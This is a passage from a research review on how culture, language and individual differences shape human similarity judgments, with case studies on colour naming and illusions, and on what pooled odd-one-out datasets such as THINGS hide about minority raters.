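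Text can't cleanly separate the two explanations, because people who think thematically may also write more about what cows eat. Le and colleagues tried to address this problem with 105 further sets that did not offer a choice between a kind and a scene. In one, people chose whether yesterday or tomorrow is more closely related to today. The analytic-holistic theory predicts nothing about these sets, but the word lists predicted those answers too. The statistical models accounted for 26 percent of the variation in answers on these sets and 30 percent on the main ones.

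Those percentages include variation that the models attribute to particular people and sets of words, so they do not show how much word statistics explain by themselves. The test makes the explanation from experience plausible but does not show that it is right.

A language's grammar could also affect how its speakers group objects. Chinese speakers have to add a word called a classifier when they count objects, and one classifier covers many long, flexible things, including snakes, rivers and trousers. In 2007 Saalbach and Imai compared Chinese speakers with speakers of German, which has no such system. Two things seemed slightly more similar to the Chinese speakers if they shared a classifier, but this mattered much less than being the same kind of thing or belonging to the same scene.

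These explanations call for different corrections to a model. If Chinese and American people have different ideas of similarity, an engineer might adapt a model by giving all thematic relations a little more weight. If they have different experiences, the correction would vary by object, perhaps large for cows and zero for trains. The engineer could find it only by collecting judgments of many particular objects.

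Another study suggests that how people group objects depends heavily on which objects they see. Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging cultural and cognitive perspectives on similarity reasoning*, gave 84 sets of objects to adults in the United States and Italy. Within each country, people agreed closely about which sets called for a thematic answer (0.92 to 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). But each person's answers varied considerably from set to set, so very few people are consistently thematic or taxonomic thinkers.

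### Differences inside the West

The same study found that Italians chose thematic matches more often than Americans did. Within Italy, people who grew up in the south chose them more often than people who grew up in the north. Knight and Nisbett had found the same regional difference in 2007 among pupils at four secondary schools.

These gaps can be put next to the one between China and the United States, because both studies estimated differences in log-odds, a scale on which a step of a given size always multiplies the odds by the same amount. Suppose that the less thematic group is evenly divided on some set of words. The estimates then imply the following for the other group:

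| Less thematic group | More thematic group | Thematic answers in the more thematic group |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 62% |
| Northern Italy | Southern Italy | 63% |
| United States | Italy | 73% |

So the difference between northern and southern Italy was about as large as the one between the United States and China, and the difference between the United States and Italy was larger than both. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of words, and Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues recruited older Americans through Mechanical Turk. The Italian regions also had only 44 participants each, and the 63 percent could plausibly be from 52 to 72 percent. But the results give no reason to think the border between East and West matters more than other borders.

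Knight and Nisbett explain the Italian difference in the same way as the Chinese one, arguing that people in southern Italy depend more on one another, which encourages holistic thought. The Italian result therefore supports the theory's link between grouping and social life but undermines its usual division of the world into East and West. Researchers have reported similar regional differences within China and linked them to whether farmers traditionally grew rice or wheat.

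Schooling may also matter. Older research in Western countries found that young children and elderly adults preferred thematic matches, while people of ages in between leaned towards taxonomic ones. One explanation is that formal education teaches people to classify things, and the habit fades after they leave school. This could explain some differences between countries, but it doesn't obviously explain why two Italian regions with the same national school system would differ.

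### Mammals in Guatemala and Michigan

Most samples in this research consist of students, in China as much as in the United States. In 1997, López and colleagues compared Michigan students with the Itzaj Maya, who farm and hunt in the forests of northern Guatemala. Participants sorted the mammals of their own region into groups, then merged or divided those groups to make a family tree.

People within each group largely agreed with each other, and both groups' trees resembled the scientific classification of mammals and departed from it in similar ways. But the Itzaj made finer distinctions between animals and gave more weight to ecology, such as where an animal lives and how it relates to others in the forest. They also used these ecological relationships to reason about which animals might share a disease.

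The comparison mixes culture with expertise. The Itzaj knew their mammals from daily life, while many of the students probably knew theirs from books and television. An American hunter or forester might sort animals more like the Itzaj did. Whether the difference comes from culture or expertise, a model that learned about animals only from people who rarely encounter them would not learn the ecological relationships that the Itzaj consider important.

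The two populations live very differently, but both also placed animals in a hierarchy of kinds that broadly follows biology. If a model has learned from Americans that lizards are more similar to horses than to leaves, these results give no reason to think that people elsewhere would disagree.

### Billions of sketches

All these studies compare a few populations. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.6 billion drawings from 236 countries and territories. The drawings cover 344 concepts and were made between 2016 and 2019 in Quick, Draw!, an online game that gives players 20 seconds to draw a named thing while a neural network tries to recognize it.

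Pera and colleagues used the image network DINOv2 to group similar drawings of the same concept. Most concepts had more than one common form, with a median of two. Some people drew a whole pizza and others a slice, and phones ranged from landlines to smartphones. Nearly everyone drew a donut the same way.

They then used the odds ratio to measure which forms each country favoured. Suppose players in one country draw 800 slices and 200 whole pizzas, while players elsewhere draw 500 of each. The odds of a slice are 4 to 1 in that country and 1 to 1 elsewhere, so the odds ratio is 4. Two countries count as similar if their ratios are similar across many concepts. The United States supplied 41 percent of the drawings, so the researchers kept it from dominating by using at most 10,000 drawings of each concept from each country. They also limited this analysis to the 100 countries with the most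 drawings.

Countries with similar drawings fell into recognizable groups, including English-speaking countries, South America, Europe, the former Soviet states and Asia. The analysis used only the drawings, so this is good evidence that how people picture ordinary things varies by region.

Pera and colleagues also report a less secure result, that similarity between drawings matched cultural distance 32 percent better than similarity between words did. They took their measure of cultural distance from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs. When they repeated the analysis with only the 25 or 50 countries that had the most drawings, the advantage shrank to between 3 and 4 percent. The comparison also put words at a disadvantage, because the word measure gave countries with the same main language identical values and so could not distinguish Australia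 from the United States.

The drawings probably understate some differences. The dataset contains only drawings that the game's network recognized, and the network had learned from earlier players, a large share of them American. If people in a small country drew houses in an unusual way, the network may have recognized fewer of their drawings, and the rest would be missing from the data. Mainland China is also absent from the list of the 100 countries with the most drawings, so the study can't extend the comparison that most of the triad research relies on.

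Two people who draw a fish differently may also agree completely about what is similar to a fish, since one common difference was only whether it faced left or right. Variation in drawings matters more when a dataset uses words, because each person has to imagine the object, whereas THINGS workers who saw a photograph of a phone all judged the same phone.

### How much would an odd-one-out dataset record?

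The best-supported difference is that Chinese participants choose thematic matches somewhat more often than Americans do. Studies more than thirty years apart have found this difference, in children and adults, and when everyone answered in English. An odd-one-out dataset with raters from both countries could well show it too, but it would probably be weaker and affect a small share of the answers.

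The wording of the question is one reason. Ji, Le and their colleagues asked which things were most closely related, and grass is related to cows. People asked to pick the thing least like the others may think more about kinds and appearance, whatever their culture. The THINGS workers also judged photographs, while most of the adult studies used words. Carstensen, Saponaro and colleagues tested both formats and found that Italians gave more taxonomic answers to words than to pictures, while Americans showed no clear difference. The gap between two countries can therefore depend on the format.

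Most random triplets also don't offer a choice between pairing objects of the same kind and pairing objects from the same scene (a thematic pair). Suppose that 5 in 100 do, and that Chinese raters would choose the thematic pair in these 9 percentage points more often than Americans. Replacing every American rater with a Chinese one would then change fewer than 5 answers in 1,000 across the whole dataset, which would barely affect a model's overall score. But on a triplet where 46 percent of Americans and 55 percent of Chinese raters choose the thematic pair, the two countries' majority answers would differ, and a model could match only one of them.

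Finding such differences would take deliberate effort. A researcher would need about 460 people from each country to detect a gap between 56 and 65 percent on a single triplet by the usual statistical standards, but THINGS has only one answer for most triplets. Le and colleagues needed far fewer people because they chose triads that offered the relevant choice and had each person judge all of them.

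A researcher who labelled those raters only as Eastern or Western would still lose much of the information. The labels would group Hong Kong students, whose answers did not depend on the language of the test, with Beijing students, whose answers did. They would also group northern and southern Italians with Americans, and the Itzaj do not obviously fit either label. It would be more useful to record the region where raters grew up, the languages they speak, the language of the test and their familiarity with the objects.

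## Do colour words change which colours look alike?

Colour allows a cleaner comparison than cows and chickens do, because instruments can measure the stimuli and researchers have recorded colour words in many languages. English speakers use one basic word for all blues, while Russian speakers have to choose between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue). Speakers of some other languages use the same word for green and blue. If such words affect which colours look alike, a model adjusted to English speakers' judgments will reproduce English colour categories along with the properties of human colour vision.

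### 330 chips in 110 languages

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages, most of them from industrialized societies, and argued that basic colour words everywhere follow a common pattern. To test this more widely, they and William Merrifield ran the World Color Survey between 1976 and 1980. As *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* describes, the survey covered 110 unwritten languages from small, non-industrialized societies, with about 24 speakers of each. Each participant named 330 colour chips, shown one at a time. The chips covered 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from white to black. Participants also chose the best example of each colour word, called its focal colour.

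*Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation* reports that the focal colours clustered around those English speakers call red, green, yellow, blue, black and white. The boundaries between words varied more. Most of the languages had two to six basic colour words, compared with eleven in English, so each word covered a larger range of colours.

Speakers of the same language don't always agree on colour names either. Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) found in *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* that the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colours unnamed and agreed on names for few of the rest. The familiar colour categories appeared only when the researchers looked at patterns across individual speakers.

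### Two colours that look like brothers

In categorical perception, two colours from the same category look more alike than the measured distance between them predicts, and two from different categories look less alike. If the categories come from language, speakers of different languages should show this effect at different places in the colour range.

In the early 1970s Eleanor Rosch Heider reported that the Dani of New Guinea remembered English focal colours especially well, although their language has no words for most of them. This suggested that colour categories don't depend on language. In *Color categories are not universal* (2000), Roberson, Davies and Davidoff tried to replicate her work with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour words, but found no such advantage. In *Color categories* (2005), Roberson, Davidoff and colleagues then tested the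 Himba, the Namibian herders who also took part in the illusion studies. Their language, like Berinmo, had five basic colour words at the time.

One of their experiments was the odd-one-out task in all but name. Twelve Himba adults saw three chips of equal lightness and saturation and said which two looked most like each other, "in the way that brothers look like each other". The researchers predicted that people would pair chips with the same name. If all three had the same name, they predicted that people would pair the two furthest from the boundary with the neighbouring word. The table shows how often people made the predicted choice, in percent:

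| Boundary | Himba | Berinmo speakers | English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English *blue* and *green* | 54 | 65 | 72 |
| Berinmo *nol* and *wor* | 56 | 79 | 45 |
| Himba *burou* and *dumbu* | 76 | 52 | 46 |

The researchers treat 50 percent as chance, presumably because few people would pair the outer two of three neighbouring colours. Each group made the predicted choice most often at its own language's boundary.

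The Himba and Berinmo boundaries are close together. Berinmo *nol* and Himba *burou* both cover green and blue, and Berinmo *wor* and Himba *dumbu* both cover yellow. But 92 percent of Berinmo speakers called one yellowish green chip *nol*, while only 18 percent of the Himba called it *burou*. This small difference between the boundaries was enough to change which colours people paired.

A memory test showed a similar pattern. Participants saw a chip for five seconds, waited another five, then had to pick it out from a pair. The Himba were right 81 percent of the time when the two chips were on different sides of the boundary between *burou* and *dumbu*, and 65 percent when they were on the same side. At the boundary between blue and green, the Himba scored 59 percent for chips on different sides and 61 percent for chips on the same side, while English speakers scored 74 and 63 percent.

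### Vision, memory or silent naming?

Steven Pinker had already objected to experiments like these. Someone who has to pair two of three similar colour chips, with no hint about how to choose, may silently name them and pair the two with the same name. Someone who has to remember a chip may remember its name as well as its appearance. Neither would mean that the colours look different to speakers of different languages.

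Roberson and colleagues tested the objection on sets in which all three chips had the same name, so people couldn't choose by comparing names. The Himba still made the predicted choice 79 percent of the time, and Berinmo speakers 77 percent. This rules out the simplest form of silent naming, but people could still have thought of two chips as good examples of *burou* and the third as a doubtful one.

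Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007), in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, used a task with a correct answer. Participants saw one blue square above two others and pressed a key to show which of the lower squares was identical to it. All three squares stayed on the screen until the participant answered, so the task required almost no memory. The researchers measured how much faster people were when the wrong square lay across the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy* from the other two than when all three lay on the same side. For English speakers, they used each person's own boundary between light and dark blue, which on average fell in nearly the same place as the Russian speakers' boundary.

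Participants did the task under three conditions: with nothing else to do, while remembering a pattern of shaded squares, and while silently rehearsing an eight-digit number. Rehearsing the number was meant to occupy the language system. These are the average advantages for closely similar blues, in milliseconds, for the 21 people analysed in each group:

| Condition | Russian speakers | English speakers |
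|---|---|---|
| No second task | 124 | 14 |
| Remembering a pattern | 109 | 11 |
| Rehearsing a number | −64 | 3 |

The Russian speakers' advantage disappeared when they rehearsed a number. It reversed, but not by a statistically significant amount. Rehearsal should not have removed the advantage if years of speaking Russian had permanently sharpened their vision around this boundary. Winawer and colleagues conclude that language influences the decision as a person makes it. They could not tell whether words change the early processing of the colours or only the later choice between the squares.

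Other evidence makes it unlikely that silent naming is the whole explanation. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* (Wakui, Mylonas and colleagues, 2025) discusses a patient with brain damage who could barely name or sort colours. When he had to pick the odd one out, he still chose by category rather than by perceptual distance. Perhaps people need words to learn colour categories but not to use them later.

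Brain recordings haven't settled the matter. Cognition and Culture's *Language and colour, again* reproduces the abstract of a 2009 study that found that the two Greek words for blue affect an early brain response to those colours. But Wakui and colleagues point out that other studies found effects of colour categories only at later stages, and that language may influence even early responses.

### Does the Russian result replicate?

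Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task without the second tasks. They showed each pair of colours 40 times, compared with four in the original, but their monitor could reproduce only 15 of the 20 blues. In Aberdeen, 17 Russian speakers were no faster across the boundary than within a category, and neither were 18 controls. Another 20 Russian speakers in Moscow showed no advantage either.

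Martinovic and colleagues suspect that the original effect came from the darker blues, which are harder to tell apart on a light background. The same-side comparisons included these difficult pairs, and they may have slowed the Russian speakers more, since those speakers were slower overall. This could explain an advantage in the ordinary condition, but it doesn't readily explain why rehearsing digits removed the advantage and remembering a pattern didn't, because the dark pairs were equally dark during both tasks.

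The failed replication also had trouble detecting an effect that the researchers expected, so it is limited evidence against a similar effect for Russian blues. In Moscow, they included the boundary between light blue and green, where they expected an effect, and their main analysis found none there either. A comparison of the full distributions of response times did find one, but slower responses to the bluer pairs may have produced it.

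A much larger study also found no significant difference. Vanek, Hilton and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic encoding and blue shade discrimination*, tested 3,912 native speakers of 80 languages, 16 of which have separate words for light and dark blue. Participants saw a grid of blue tiles with the middle one missing and quickly chose which of two tiles completed it. Speakers of those 16 languages were not significantly faster or more accurate. The published abstract doesn't say how small a difference the study could have detected, but with so many participants, a large and general advantage seems unlikely.

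Other recent results support an effect of language. *Bilinguals perceive shades differently based on which language they are using* (Dolan, 2024) reports that Lithuanian-Norwegian bilinguals told light from dark blue faster while using Lithuanian, which has two words for blue, than while using Norwegian, which has one. The same people took part in both languages, so differences between groups of people can't explain the result.

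Wakui and colleagues asked Himba and British participants to find the one different colour among 12 squares, which takes about a second and leaves little time to name each square. One set of colours ran from *burou* to *serandu*, the Himba word that covers red. The Himba were 47 milliseconds faster when the odd colour had a different Himba name from the others than when it had the same name. For British participants, who have different names for all the colours in these pairs, the difference was only 16 milliseconds. The British were much faster overall, but among nine people from each group with similar speeds, the difference was still 36 milliseconds for the Himba and 8 for the British.

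By then the Himba had borrowed a separate word for green, *grine*, and they found a green square among blue ones faster than among other greens, as British participants did. In the earlier study, when they used *burou* for both green and blue, they had shown no effect at this boundary. The two studies used different tasks, so this isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, but the results are what one would expect if a new word creates a new perceptual boundary.

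The evidence for an effect of language is better for judgments of similarity than for the ability to tell colours apart, and the Russian result in particular is now doubtful. The effect matters for a human reference even if it comes from silent naming. People doing an odd-one-out task have ample time to name what they see, and the dataset records only their choices. If Himba and English speakers choose differently because they silently name the colours, a model trained on one group's answers will be wrong about the other's.

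### Why colour vocabularies resemble each other

More colour words let speakers communicate more precisely, but also give them more to learn and use. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (2018) proposes that languages balance these two demands, and tests the idea on the World Color Survey and American English.

In the model, a speaker sees a colour, forms a slightly blurred mental representation of it, and says a word. Complexity is the amount of information that the word carries about the speaker's representation. Accuracy is the amount of information that it gives the listener about the colour itself. Both are measured in bits. An efficient language minimizes

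complexity − β × accuracy

where β, a positive number, sets how much accuracy is worth.

As a simplified example of this balance, suppose that all colours lie on a scale from 0 to 100 and are equally common, and that a language divides the scale into equal categories. The listener hears a word and guesses the middle of its category. With one word, the average error is 25. With two words it is 12.5, with four 6.25 and with eight about 3.1. Each doubling adds one bit of complexity but reduces the error by less than the previous doubling did. If one bit counts as much as 10 units of error, the best choice among these is two words. If it counts as much as 5 units, the best choice is four.

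So languages can differ in how many colour words they have and still all be efficient. The real colour space is also less regular than this scale, which makes some ways of dividing it better than others and can lead unrelated languages to similar divisions. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) summarizes the finding that actual naming systems come close to the best possible balance and that the ideal systems often closely resemble real ones.

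The account does not rule out other influences. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* examines an earlier theory that languages divide colours optimally. That theory works for up to six categories but does not predict the eleven found in English and many other languages. Roberson and colleagues add that similar vocabularies don't require universal categories in the mind. If a word has to cover neighbouring colours, a language that already has words for dark, light and red has only a few sensible places to put the next two words.

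### Where a model would be wrong

Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that Himba and English children judge the similarity of colours in much the same way before they learn colour words. This suggests that people start with a shared sense of which colours look alike, and that language then makes colours on either side of the boundary between two words look slightly more different.

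If a boundary between colour words makes the colours on either side look slightly more different, it changes which pair looks most alike only when two pairs are almost equally similar. Suppose three colours lie at 0, 1 and 1.9 on a scale. The second and third are the closest pair, 0.9 apart. If a word boundary between them makes that distance seem 20 percent larger, it becomes 1.08, and the first and second are now the closest pair. If the third colour lay at 4 instead, the first and second would be the closest pair with or without the boundary. The judgments of a model matched to English speakers should therefore agree with those of Himba speakers for most sets of colours. They should differ mainly when two pairs are almost equally similar and the colours lie near a boundary that only one of the languages has.

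*How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network* (Tomasello, Shaman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates such local stretching in simulated networks trained with either Russian or English colour words. The networks' responses to shades of blue differed by an average of 11.93 with Russian words and 7.92 with English ones. For shades of green, which both languages cover with one word, the averages were almost identical, at 7.08 and 7.05. This shows that words can have such a local effect in a network, but not that they do so in people.

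An engineer could use a language's colour-naming data to predict where an English-based model is likely to be wrong, then collect new judgments only for close comparisons near the boundaries between that language's colour words. The data would have to be recent, because the Himba gained a boundary between green and blue in less than two decades. The boundaries can also depend on which pictures are in the collection. When Martinovic and colleagues showed their Moscow participants mostly light blues on a white background, the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy* was about one and a half steps lighter than when they showed mostly dark blues. The boundary between light blue and green barely moved.

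This shortcut may not work for the photographs of objects in THINGS. Roberson and colleagues cite research on manufactured objects such as containers, in which speakers of different languages grouped the objects differently when naming them but judged their similarity alike. They suggest that words matter more for colour because the spectrum has no obvious breaks.

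## How much do individuals differ, and what does averaging hide?

People who grow up in the same country and speak the same language can still disagree about what is similar to what. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of an ordinary concept exist within one population.

### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

The participants were 1,799 people in the United States, recruited through Mechanical Turk. Half judged ten animals and half judged ten politicians. Each person saw one name, such as *finch*, with all 36 pairs of the other nine names, and said which member of each pair was more similar to the finch. Every question came up twice, and people repeated their answer 88 percent of the time, so they weren't guessing.

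Marti and colleagues report an average agreement between people of 50 percent, and as little as 33 percent for some names. They take this to mean that two people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But when a question has only two answers, two members of a large group agree about half the time if the group is evenly split, and more often if it isn't. The 33 percent must therefore measure something other than plain agreement, so these figures shouldn't be compared directly with the 88 percent.

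The main analysis used a program to sort people who had judged the same name into clusters with similar answers. The program was weighted toward few clusters and added more only if they explained the answers much better, allowing for how often people contradict themselves. With up to 100 people per name, it found 5 to 13 clusters for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians.

To estimate how many more clusters a larger sample would reveal, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use for undiscovered species. If many clusters have only one member, the sample probably missed others. In its basic form, the formula squares the number of one-person clusters, divides by twice the number of two-person clusters, and adds the result to the observed count. Suppose that 100 people form eight clusters, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula adds 16 / 4 = 4, for a total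 of 12. With a refined version, Marti and colleagues conclude that even common nouns have at least 10 to 30 variants.

This matters because people often have different variants. The chance that two random people belonged to the same cluster was between 14 and 70 percent for the animals, and between 13 and 33 percent for the politicians.

The exact counts are uncertain. Each person answered both versions of a question in one session, so memory may have made people look more consistent than they are. The program would then have counted some of the ordinary variation in people's answers as separate concepts. On the other hand, 36 questions about ten animals can reveal only some of the ways people differ. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered yes-or-no questions about features, produced similar numbers of clusters. Most people agreed that seals are slippery but disagreed about whether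 seals are graceful.

The participants also guessed how many people in 100 would agree with each of their answers. They typically guessed about two thirds, whether the true figure was 80 percent or close to zero. Researchers may well do the same. If so, checking whether the answers in a dataset seem sensible is a poor way to find out how many people agree with them.

### Does one illusion predict another?

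People might differ mainly in how easily context misleads them. If so, a short test could measure this in each rater and predict many of their other judgments.

Most studies of illusions count against this. Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, tested 30 people on 13 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions. Participants adjusted one part of each figure until it appeared to match another. Their repeated adjustments were consistent, except for a contrast illusion. But how strongly a person experienced one illusion mostly did not predict well how strongly they experienced another, unless the two were variants of the same figure.

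The study also failed to confirm a proposed cause in the brain. The primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process input from the eyes, is more than three times as large in some people as in others. Earlier research had linked a larger area to weaker illusions, but Jastrzębowska and colleagues found no such link for the same illusions.

Other researchers have had similar results. *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O'Brien-Cornsweet illusions* reports that its data were seven to nine times more probable if susceptibilities to the three illusions were uncorrelated than if they were correlated. *No common factor for illusory percepts* measures how long people see an ambiguous figure in one of two ways before it switches to the other. These durations were only weakly or moderately correlated across figures, except for a strong correlation between the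 Coffer pattern and the drawing that looks like either a vase or two faces.

Makowski, Te and colleagues (2023) disagree in *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor*. They gave 250 people 1,340 quick questions about ten illusions, such as which of two lines was longer, and varied both the real difference and the strength of the illusion. People misled by one illusion tended to be misled by others, and one general factor explained 48 percent of the variation in the scores. They think earlier studies missed this factor because many were small and asked people to adjust one figure until it matched another. But they did not include a version without illusions, so the factor may partly reflect general skill at comparing lines and shapes. They also accepted anyone fluent in English, so differences between countries could have contributed to it.

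The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If two illusions share nothing except the general factor, the correlation between them is the product of their correlations with that factor. Those correlations were 0.76 for the Müller-Lyer illusion and 0.65 for the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer, so the correlation between the two would be 0.49. For White's illusion and the Delboeuf illusion, in which a surrounding ring changes a circle's apparent size, it would be 0.35 × 0.19 = 0.07. The average over all 45 pairs of illusions is about 0.27, so one illusion accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in another. With 30 participants, Jastrzębowska and colleagues could not have established a correlation below 0.37. Both studies are therefore compatible with a general tendency that is too weak for one illusion to stand in for the rest.

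### What pooling does to a minority

A pooled reference merges everyone's answers and ignores who gave them. Suppose that a share *w* of the raters belongs to group A and the rest to group B. On some triplet, members of A pair the cow with the chicken with probability *a*, and members of B do so with probability *b*. Otherwise, they pair the cow with the grass. A model that doesn't receive the group as input has to give one probability, *q*, for everyone. Let

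P = w × a + (1 − w) × b

be the weighted mean of the two groups' rates. With the logarithmic loss used in training, the model's average loss is

−P × ln q − (1 − P) × ln(1 − q)

The slope of this loss is −P/q + (1 − P)/(1 − q). It is negative when *q* is below P and positive when *q* is above P, so the loss is lowest at *q* = P. The best pooled prediction is therefore the weighted mean of the groups' answer rates, and it depends on nothing else about those rates. The same proof works for any number of groups.

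Take some invented numbers. Group A pairs the cow with the chicken 80 percent of the time, and group B 30 percent of the time. If 90 percent of the raters belong to A, the pooled rate is 72 + 3 = 75 percent. If the groups are equally large, it is 40 + 15 = 55 percent. Either way, the majority answer is the chicken. The table compares a model that always gives this answer with one that also receives the rater's group and picks that group's favourite:

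| Invented example: percentage of answers matched | Group A | Group B | Everyone, 90/10 sample | Everyone, 50/50 sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always pairs the cow with the chicken | 80 | 30 | 75 | 55 |
| Gives each group's favourite answer | 80 | 70 | 79 | 75 |

For group B, the pooled model scores 40 points lower than it could, which is worse than tossing a coin. In the 90/10 sample, this lowers the total score by only 4 points, to 75 percent. A noise ceiling calculated from the most popular answer would also be 75 percent, so the pooled model appears to match people as well as any model could. But that ceiling limits only models that have no information about who is answering.

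People with colour-vision deficiency are a small group whose judgments can differ consistently from everyone else's. Difficulty telling reds from greens affects about one man in 12 and one woman in 200 of northern European descent, and is rarer in many other populations. Hebart and colleagues' criteria for excluding THINGS workers did not include a colour-vision test. At those rates, about 400 of the 11,019 workers who reported being male or female (less than 4 percent) would have the condition. Even if all of them disagreed with everyone else about a triplet that depends on red and green, a model that ignored them would lose fewer than 4 percentage points on that triplet.

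Colour-blind people are unusually easy to identify, because the inherited condition lasts for life and a short test detects it. Levels, the dataset for testing AligNet, excluded them. This makes the answers more uniform, but a model's score on Levels doesn't show how well it matches colour-blind people.

### What is in the THINGS noise ceiling?

All the published estimates of the THINGS ceiling, including the 67.2 percent that Muttenthaler and colleagues used in 2022, are close to 68 percent. Two different populations could produce this figure. In one, everyone has the same preferences but gives the popular answer only about 68 percent of the time. In the other, each person always gives the same answer, but about 32 percent of people disagree with the popular answer to any given question. Training on pooled judgments would produce the same model in both cases. That model would describe each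 person well in the first population, but it would not describe anyone well in the second.

Asking people the same question twice can separate the two. Suppose that a particular person pairs the cow with the chicken with probability *r*. The person gives the same answer twice with probability r² + (1 − r)². If *r* has mean P and variance V across people, the average rate of self-agreement is

P² + (1 − P)² + 2V

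Two different people agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². The same person asked twice therefore agrees more often by 2V, twice the variance in people's steady preferences. If everyone has the same preferences, V is zero, and people agree with each other as often as with themselves. In the invented 90/10 sample, different people agree 62.5 percent of the time, and the same person agrees with their earlier answer 67 percent of the time. This 4.5-point gap is the only sign of group B in the pooled answers.

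When Hebart and colleagues showed people the same triplets repeatedly, each person's answers agreed with one another 86 percent of the time. They also showed those triplets to different people. The rate at which two people agree must be lower than the ceiling of about 68 percent. For example, if 25 people split 17, 6 and 2, the most common answer gets 68 percent of the choices, but two people picked at random agree only 51 percent of the time.

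On average, people give the most popular answer to a THINGS triplet 68 percent of the time. In a large population, two random people can't agree more often than that, so they disagree on at least 32 percent of triplets. When the same person answers a triplet again, they repeat their earlier answer 86 percent of the time and change it only 14 percent of the time. More than half of the disagreement between people therefore comes from stable differences between individuals, provided that memory didn't inflate the 86 percent. If memory accounts for 10 of those 86 points, stable differences still explain at least a quarter of the disagreement.

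By the same reasoning, and again ignoring memory, people give their own favourite answer between 86 and 93 percent of the time, so a model with perfect information about each person could score that high. The best pooled maps of the objects already score about 64 percent, and pooled maps can gain only about 4 more points. Hebart and colleagues likewise conclude that collecting more answers of the same kind would bring little improvement, and suggest studying individual differences instead.

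"Steady" here means over a few minutes, since the repeats came so soon. Someone who is thinking about colour may give the same answer twice today and a different one next week. Repeating the triplets after a week would reduce the effects of memory and mood. Even then, the results could show only that people differ. Researchers would need to know more about the raters to find out whether the differences follow culture, education or colour vision.

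### A map that describes nobody

Psychologists often average people's similarity judgments to build maps in which similar things lie close together, and they have worried about this averaging for decades. The usual technique, multidimensional scaling, looks for positions whose distances match the judgments. Ashby, Maddox and Lee warned in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling* (1994) that such a map often fits averaged data extremely well even when it fits no individual's judgments. They suspected that averaging makes the data more symmetrical than any one person's judgments.

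An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of a group judges only by colour and the other half only by shape. They compare a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle. For the people who judge by colour, two objects are at distance 0 if they have the same colour and at distance 1 if they don't. The same rule applies to shape for the people who judge by shape. On average, objects that differ only in colour or only in shape are at distance 0.5, and objects that differ in both are at distance 1.

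These averages fit a map with colour on one axis and shape on the other, if distance is measured by adding the differences along the two axes. A reader would conclude from the map that people give colour and shape equal weight, although nobody in the group does.

In 1970 J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang published a method called individual-differences scaling, or INDSCAL, that avoids this particular mistake. As Willem Heiser explains in a 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society, researchers before then had usually averaged the judgments and treated differences between people as random variation. INDSCAL instead assumes that everyone uses the same dimensions but gives them different weights. For a map with two dimensions, the distance between two objects for a particular person is

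√(w₁ × (difference on dimension 1)² + w₂ × (difference on dimension 2)²)

where w₁ and w₂ are that person's weights. Someone with a weight of 4 for colour and 1 for shape perceives a difference in colour as twice as large as an equal difference in shape, because the square root of 4 is 2. A weight of zero means that the person ignores the dimension. In the example, half of the group would have weights of 1 and 0, and the other half 0 and 1. The shared map would be the same square as before, but it would no longer imply that everyone uses both dimensions.

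The assumption can fail because weights stretch or shrink a whole dimension for one person and can't move a single object along it. If most people place whales near the fish and a few place them near the cows, no choice of weights for the existing dimensions can express the disagreement. The method also assumes that the dimensions are independent for everyone, but someone might treat size and fierceness in animals as nearly the same thing. MacCallum (1976), in *Effects on Indscal of Non-Orthogonal Perceptions of Object Space Dimensions*, simulated people who violated this second assumption. INDSCAL fitted their judgments extremely well, but it distorted the shared map and produced negative weights, which make no sense as amounts of attention. A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the method has described individuals correctly.

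### Eight people and their brains

INDSCAL needs many judgments from each person. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed fewer because they started with DreamSim, an image model trained on many people's similarity judgments. DreamSim represents each picture by 1,792 numbers. For each of eight people, the researchers learned a weight for every number, with a penalty for moving the weights far from 1. This is close to INDSCAL's assumption that people share the same dimensions but weight them differently.

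The eight people each had 45 minutes to arrange the same 100 pictures inside a circle, placing similar ones close together. Chong and colleagues fitted the weights to 80 pictures at a time and tested them on the other 20. The correlation between the model's similarities and the person's own rose for all eight people, from an average of 0.245 to 0.314. Part of this gain could come from fitting the arrangement task, which was the same for everyone, rather than individual differences. But the adjusted models also largely reproduced which participants made similar judgments, and a single adjustment for everyone could not have done that.

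The same people had viewed thousands of pictures in an MRI scanner. Pictures that a person judged similar tended to produce similar responses in that person's brain, but the average correlation was only 0.15. Chong and colleagues also compared all 28 pairs of participants and found that people who judged alike did not have noticeably more similar brain responses. The correlation between similarity in judgments and similarity in brain responses was −0.19, which is not significantly different from zero.

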